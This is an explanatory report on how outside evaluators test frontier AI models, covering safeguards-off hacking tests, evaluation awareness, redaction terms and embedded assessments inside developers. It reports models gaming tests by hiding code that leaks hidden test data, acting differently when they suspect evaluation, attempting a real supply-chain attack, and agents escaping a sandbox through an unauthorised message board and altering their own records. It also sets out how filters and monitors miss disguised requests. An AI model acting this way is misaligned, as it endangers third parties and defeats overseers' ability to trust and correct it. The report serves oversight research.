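On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a clear example of testing with safeguards off. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network more secure than its earlier ones. AISI had reviewed the network's security design and had not planted a way in, so a model had to find its own.

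GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

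GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This is a large improvement since June, when no model the institute had tested could complete an easier network, "Doing Life", which had only basic defences and a planted route.

Several conditions limit what the result means for the public product:

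- The models ran with their hacking safeguards disabled.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.
- The network was a simulation and had no real company's staff or customers using it.

Only the first of these conditions concerns the product; the others concern the target, and turning the safeguards on would not change them. A test with safeguards on would show what a ChatGPT subscriber could get from the model, but not whether an alert security team could stop the attack.

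The setup error is the hardest of the four to account for, because no calculation can correct for it. The extra access may have let the models skip an easy step or the hardest one, and only repeating the test with the intended access would show which. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust, provided that Sol started with the same extra access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The report contains no result with safeguards on, so it does not show that any subscriber can break into a company or that the public product is safe.

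The finding still matters to people who will never use the unprotected model, because safeguards can fail, thieves can steal weights, and another developer may release an equally capable model with weaker protection. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Testing without safeguards is right for that purpose because defenders need to know what an attacker might eventually have.

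### How agent software changes a score

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it ran the model in its own agent software. When it ran the same model in OpenAI's Codex software, it estimated less than one hour.

This difference is much larger than the difference between successive models. Someone who compared the result in Codex with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's software would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse.

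For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run exactly the same tasks in both programs, though it expected the two sets to be reasonably comparable. It called the findings preliminary, and the direction of the difference is therefore more certain than its size.

METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for slightly different ways of working from those METR's tasks require. METR also tried a simple program that automatically condenses long sessions, but it also performed worse than METR's main software, perhaps because METR had spent much less time refining it.

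The model's low score in Codex did not change METR's conclusion about risk, because METR wanted to know the most the model could do, and the model had scored higher in METR's own program. Only a program that produced a still higher score could have raised METR's estimate. METR thought such a program might exist but would probably not change its conclusions.

Neither figure measures how useful the model is to someone who works with Codex. METR's tasks require an agent to finish alone, whereas a programmer using Codex can answer the model's questions, correct its mistakes and give it work that suits it. To measure ordinary use, an evaluator would need to test the model in the software customers use, on tasks like theirs, with the safeguards on. A low score on such a test would not reassure evaluators about what the model could do in better software.

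Changing the agent software sometimes makes little difference. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 of 16 steps towards a full attack. When the software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, the average rose only to 10.75. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a change of software will have a small effect like this one or a large one like METR's.

A comparison can be unfair even when the models have the same token budget. METR could not request several alternative outputs at once through OpenAI's interface, so its software used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this reason. AISI has found that the limit on computing also affects how fast the best models seem to improve. A report should therefore state the agent software's version, the tools it offered and the token budget, as well as the model's name.

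### Two filters are not always better than one

Testing with all safeguards on or all off does not show how much each one contributes. Developers often combine several, and an evaluator who has tested each separately may not be able to estimate their combined effect by multiplying the results.

Suppose the chat service has two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the service blocks a request if either filter flags it. A request gets through only if both filters miss it:

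P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

Two filters might each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the requests that the first missed, so only 1% get through both. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in both cases, so the evaluator has to test them together.

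Errors tend to coincide when some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised, and each filter misses 1% of the plain ones and 91% of the disguised ones. Each filter still misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type, the two filters together miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

An attacker who sends only disguised requests would get about 83% of them through. The evaluator should therefore report the combined rate for each type of request.

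The way a developer connects the filters also matters. In Fable 5's hacking safeguards, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate model. The system then uses the verdicts of both to decide whether to block the conversation. If the probe does not flag a request, the second model never sees it. Suppose each filter in an arrangement like this misses 10%, and both must flag a request to block it. If their errors are independent, the system misses

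0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%

which is worse than either filter alone.

| Arrangement | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 10% |
| The second filter checks only what the first flags | 19% | 10% |

These percentages are invented and do not describe Anthropic's filters. The second arrangement lets the developer run the more expensive filter on only part of the traffic, and it produces fewer false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, this arrangement blocks 0.25% of them, compared with 9.75% when either filter can block. A developer can also set the first filter to flag more requests, so that it misses few harmful ones. In a long task, the first filter has many chances to detect a problem.

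An evaluator can measure how often two filters miss the same harmful requests. The developer sets both filters to record a verdict on every request without blocking anything, and the evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests and counts how many both filters missed. If each filter missed about 100, a count near 10 suggests independent errors, and a count near 100 means that the filters miss mostly the same requests. If the developer does not share the separate verdicts, the evaluator can still measure how many requests get through the complete system but cannot tell which filter to improve.

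A fixed set of requests cannot show what happens when an attacker learns from each refusal and tries again, so skilled people should also attack the complete system. Account monitoring needs a separate test because it may take days to detect a pattern across many conversations. If the developer has exempted the evaluator's accounts from suspension, the test will not measure that safeguard.

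## Reading, publishing and acting on the findings

After testing, the evaluator must decide what the scores mean and how much to publish, and the developer must decide whether to change the release. Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to tell what the scores mean. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon and trusted none of them.

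### Three time horizons for one model

METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. On METR's usual software tasks, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. In one task, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the hidden tests.

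The time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these rates put it below, at and above 16 hours respectively.

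Each choice has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do the work, but 11.3 hours is too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

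METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

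This reasoning is sensible but weaker than a direct measurement, because the benchmark scores came from the developer and extrapolating from a trend cannot detect a model that departs from it. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" next to METR's conclusion would probably assume that the figure supported it. METR avoided this misreading by publishing all three estimates and stating that none was robust. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a lower rate in another evaluator's test would not necessarily mean that the model had improved.

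Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make results useful now that the main AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that access does not guarantee useful results. METR had more access than most evaluators get, but the model cheated so often that METR's tasks could not produce a reliable figure. When a developer announces that an outsider had "full access", readers still need to know what the outsider measured and how well the measurement worked.

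### When the model suspects a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was working in. In 2025, Apollo was unsure how far to trust Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour because of this kind of evaluation awareness.

The problem has since worsened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this each time, but evaluators are left with very few runs in which it showed no suspicion.

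If an evaluator makes 1,000 runs with such a model and sees no misbehaviour, the rule of three puts the failure rate in the test below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But only about 40 of those runs would contain no sign that the model suspected a test, and 40 runs without misbehaviour can only show that the rate is below 7.5%. Collecting 1,000 runs with no sign of suspicion would take about 25,000 attempts, or six weeks at 600 runs a day. A longer testing window would give the evaluator time to collect more of these runs, but the model may still have recognised some of the tests without mentioning it.

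Evaluators also cannot assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong belief about what the test was measuring.

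Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For instance, a model may continue despite a warning because it has inferred that the test rewards persistence.

A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

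The two results may be compatible, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring was flawed, so its low cheating rate in obvious traps may mainly show that it recognises traps.

### What evaluators can do about it

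The easiest check is to run the same scenario with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the behaviour changes, the evaluator should not rely on good results from that scenario. Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

Comparing tests with real use is more informative, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds other methods to fixed tests, including monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. An outside evaluator usually has no records of real use before release, unless the developer shares records of its own staff using the model.

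Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also check whether it suspects a test without saying so. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2 this way, it found signs in 43% of them that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without this information, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result. The 43% is not comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from different tests and used a broader definition.

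None of these methods yet lets an evaluator correct a score for evaluation awareness. The most defensible approach is to treat good behaviour as weak evidence when the model probably recognised the test, but to still count bad behaviour even if the model believed that nothing was real.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 supports this rule. During a hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they depend on) against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers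 behaved similarly. An evaluator who dismissed such behaviour because the model "knew it was a test" would have missed a real danger.

### Who can edit or block a report

Evaluators of unreleased models usually sign confidentiality agreements, which affect what the public learns. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these contracts, assessors may use their results for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before any publication. The contract terms, the outputs of unreleased models and any findings made with those models are confidential.

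One excerpt makes an exception for research on a model's publicly released version, but not for research on other versions. Developers rarely release early checkpoints or versions with safeguards turned off, so under that wording OpenAI could still control the results that are most informative about dangerous abilities long after the product goes on sale. The excerpts are illustrative, and individual contracts may differ.

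According to METR, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR accepted these terms partly because developers can share technical details with evaluators only if those details stay confidential, and because developers can reasonably ask to check a report for accidental leaks. METR also wanted to try out the practical side of external evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It warned readers not to treat the result as "robust formal oversight".

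These are good reasons for an evaluator to accept such terms, since it might otherwise learn much less. But the terms also let a developer block a conclusion without the public knowing. A lack of damning reports from evaluators under such contracts is therefore only weak evidence that they found nothing damning.

Developers sometimes share non-public information with evaluators and let them publish without the developers' approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this. That report still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings so that the public learns only that a review took place.

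OpenAI's more recent principles seem to give evaluators more freedom. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than a right of approval, provided the evaluator can refuse. Allowing time for a fix is clearly justified when the finding is a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy from the report, but it is harder to justify when the finding is an estimate of what the model can do.

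For a test before release, an evaluator could propose these terms:

1. The developer reviews the draft for confidential information and factual errors within ten working days. After that, the evaluator may publish.
2. The developer can ask the evaluator to remove a specific fact, but not to change a conclusion.
3. The report marks each redaction, gives the reason and states whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic undertook to ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate, and an evaluator could ask for the same opportunity.
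4. If publishing the details of a weakness would help attackers, the evaluator withholds them until the developer has fixed it or an agreed deadline has passed. The evaluator can still disclose that the weakness exists.
5. The evaluator can publish the terms of the agreement, including who had the right to approve the report.

### Payment, jobs and future access

Outsiders still do a minority of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that performed and funded them. Developers did 68% themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the other funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The counts include only what evaluators and funders had disclosed.

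OpenAI's policy of paying assessors regardless of their results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable findings, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Developers can also compensate assessors with free use of their models, which is valuable to an organisation that runs thousands of long tests.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is meant to deal with such conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Its rules on family and friends are lenient, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

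Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who used to work for a developer, takes money from one of the developer's investors and receives a generous job offer from the developer during the test. The example shows what the standard might permit, but is not evidence that any real evaluator has softened a finding. Most of the gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could publish the past two years' employment and consulting for everyone on the team, and remove from the team anyone who is discussing a job with the developer.

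Dependence on future access is a harder problem because disclosure does not remove it. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Whatever the reason, the case shows that a developer can exclude even a government institute with a long record of testing its models. An evaluator with less standing has more reason to worry that an unwelcome report might lead a developer to withhold access.

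Using several evaluators would make each less dependent on the developer, which could not drop one without drawing attention. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants funding that continues after unflattering findings and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. But only a legal right of access would end evaluators' dependence on developers, and the EU Code, for example, lets the developer choose the evaluator.

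### Whether findings change releases

The best overall evidence is still the Belfer Center's review, in which companies had responded publicly and specifically to only 14% of the significant-risk findings. A mitigation counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so a fix announced without crediting the evaluator would not count. The sample also includes studies of models already on sale, so the 14% is not a success rate for testing before release.

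The study classed 211 of the 1,120 findings in the reports as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of these, but only one case involved binding action. The study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and transport, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would help.

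Some individual cases are better documented. They differ in who found the problem and in what changed afterwards.

| Case | Source of the concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's links to email and other services (2025) | Two outside groups | OpenAI changed some safeguards before release |
| Hostile retraining of gpt-oss (2025) | Outside reviewers of OpenAI's method | OpenAI changed its test procedure |
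| Safeguards against biological misuse | US and UK government testers | "Concrete improvements", according to OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations | Anthropic raised its risk rating and released the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

The GPT-5 case is the clearest example of an external finding that changed a product before customers received it. With gpt-oss, outsiders improved the evidence OpenAI used to make its decision. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US and UK institutes with improvements to its systems, but that passage does not specify the improvements, so it is weaker evidence.

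The Mythos 5.1 case is less direct. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These may include the disclosure of AISI's incident with Mythos 5 in July. The new rating did not stop the release.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had the largest effect of the five, but it was internal. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over safety, but it was not a success for external evaluation.

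The US government's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are harder to classify, because outsiders know too little about the government's testing to judge what part any test result played in the restrictions.

An evaluator can make the effect of its work easier to trace by asking for a written response to each significant finding. The developer would state whether it had fixed the problem, accepted the risk or disputed the result, and give its reasons. For gpt-oss, OpenAI similarly recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. If the developer reports a fix, the evaluator should repeat the original test, because the developer may have blocked only the exact attack in the report and left a close variant working.

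### A checklist for readers

Many system cards reveal little about outside tests. Brundage and colleagues note that the cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods, and that some analyses have found the quality of reporting declining. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, describes METR's findings on AI research as "consistent with" the company's own assessment. That could mean METR independently confirmed the assessment, or only that it found nothing to contradict it. Readers should look for the evaluator's own report before relying on such a statement.

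Standard reporting would make this easier. OpenAI wants assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools and agent software, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a structured public statement with required sections on the evaluation's boundary, overall result and limitations.

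Until such statements are common, readers can ask the nine questions below. The last column applies them to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more open than most. A missing answer limits what a reader can conclude, but it does not mean that the test was bad. If a report claims that a model cannot do something, the most important questions are which version was tested and how its capabilities were elicited. If a report claims that a model behaves well, it also matters how often the model treated the situation as a possible test.

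| Item | Question | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which checkpoint did the evaluator test, and is it the one on sale? | The final checkpoint and a safeguards-off version |
| Configuration | Which safeguards, agent software and settings were in use? | METR's own agent software; settings not stated |
| Access | What could the evaluator see besides the answers? | Raw reasoning; no mention of activations or fine-tuning |
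| Working days | How long did the evaluator have with a working connection? | Not stated |
| Elicitation | How hard did the evaluator try, and were scores still rising at the end? | OpenAI supplied a setup guide; token budget not stated |
| Assurances | Which conclusions depend on the developer's word? | The overall capability judgement relies partly on scores from OpenAI |
| Redactions | Who could cut or block material, and did this affect a conclusion? | OpenAI had to approve the report; METR changed no conclusions |
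| Untested parts | Which risks, behaviours and components did the evaluator leave out? | Focused on capability, not alignment; no results for biological risks |
| Effect on the decision | What did the developer change, and did anyone retest it? | Not stated |

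## Continuing the evaluation between releases

Every test described so far leads up to a release, but a new model can do harm well before then. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. These internal agents may have fewer restrictions than the public versions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that some can access model weights, production code or the systems that run safety tests. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

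The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. It also reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

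Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. The same model is more dangerous at a developer whose monitoring misses part of what its agents do, or whose staff respond slowly to warnings. An evaluator with only API access learns almost nothing about the developer's monitoring or its response times.

Testing only the final checkpoint can also miss problems that were visible in earlier ones. A bad tendency may appear halfway through training and then seem to disappear, either because training removed it or because the model learned to conceal it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives two conditions for a scheming model to pass a final test. The model would have to misbehave only when its developers were unlikely to notice, and researchers would have to understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations. If either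 condition fails, testers can in principle catch it. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried assessing companies instead of releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

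METR wanted to know whether a company's own agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It drew on its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, system cards and other published work.

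METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. This is an uncertain judgement about what the agents could have done. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

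METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could use. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

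METR was unusually frank about how depending on the companies' goodwill affected its report. It contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report does little to show which of the four companies manages its agents best.

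### The first evaluators inside developers

The report drew partly on the first embedded assessment, which a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated separately. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents.

The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses in how much activity the monitors covered and how reliably they recognised harmful behaviour. METR said one was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with access only to the model would almost certainly have missed it, which makes it the best evidence so far for having testers work inside a developer. But METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised a warning, which matters because a monitor is of little use if nobody reads its warnings in time.

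The second assessment investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at OpenAI for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

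The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data they first received had gaps, so they needed more. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

Even with six days, the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. These gaps are serious because the investigation was trying to establish why the agents acted as they did. Evaluators already inside the company could have started sooner because they would have had access agreed and some knowledge of the systems.

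In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They too found several new weaknesses. One or two people found previously unknown problems at each company within three weeks, so a longer search would probably find more.

### Assessing a training run

In July 2026, Apollo proposed training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine the later stages of a model's training, when the developer shapes its behaviour, often by setting it tasks and rewarding success. The proposal has three parts, which require different kinds of access.

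| Part | What evaluators see | What it could reveal | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate checkpoints and their raw reasoning | A tendency that later disappears from view | A competitor could use large amounts of reasoning to copy the model |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour | Evaluators learn valuable training methods |
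| Process review | A log of what staff noticed and how they responded | Whether repeated fixes taught the model to hide a problem | Less, since the developer can redact the log |

The process review addresses a problem that even a complete set of training data might not reveal. Suppose staff notice alarming remarks in a model's reasoning. They add training examples in which the reasoning looks better, and the remarks stop. A few weeks later a different alarming pattern appears, and they do the same. Each decision may be sensible, but after enough rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its reasoning.

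Training can also affect a model's reasoning by accident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the content of the model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could have made the reasoning a less reliable sign of what the model was doing. Anthropic itself disclosed the error, which an outsider testing only the final checkpoint would have had little chance of discovering.

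The developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much of it can leave. A training method is harder to protect because an evaluator can remember it, so the developer must rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could also send grading instructions to the developer and get back scores without seeing the data.

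Developers could start immediately by running a fixed set of the evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints. This requires the least access, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly and could not investigate surprising results.

Training-run assessments can take place while training continues, so they need not delay a release. But their methods cannot be checked against a known case, because nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in real training. Apollo, which intends to do these assessments itself, acknowledges this problem. It also doubts that the assessments would help developers much with debugging, since developers are already good at finding the faults that hurt their products.

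### The September promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, which asks for outside checks but does not specify this kind of access.

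### Anthropic's arrangement

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions.

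The first results, published on 5 November, show how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

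This reason is believable, because details of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions mean that readers must take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

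METR also used its new access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review suggests that evaluators working inside a company can still publish a disagreement with it.

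An older engagement had quite different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. It removed far more under the newer terms, even though they gave it less power, probably because METR had seen much more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a developer has been.

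### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Depending on the work, OpenAI offers access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and the staff responsible.

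| Assessor | Subject | Announced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published as the work proceeds |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of monitoring |
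| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Apollo's assignment is the broadest of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions about models subverting control: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. The answer to the last question affects how far the other answers can be trusted. If a model could plan subversion without visible reasoning, finding no subversion during internal use would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred.

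OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has similar redaction terms but adds a stricter one. Transluce will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but may publish results only about released models. If the most worrying behaviour appeared only in the internal model, its public report could not mention it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

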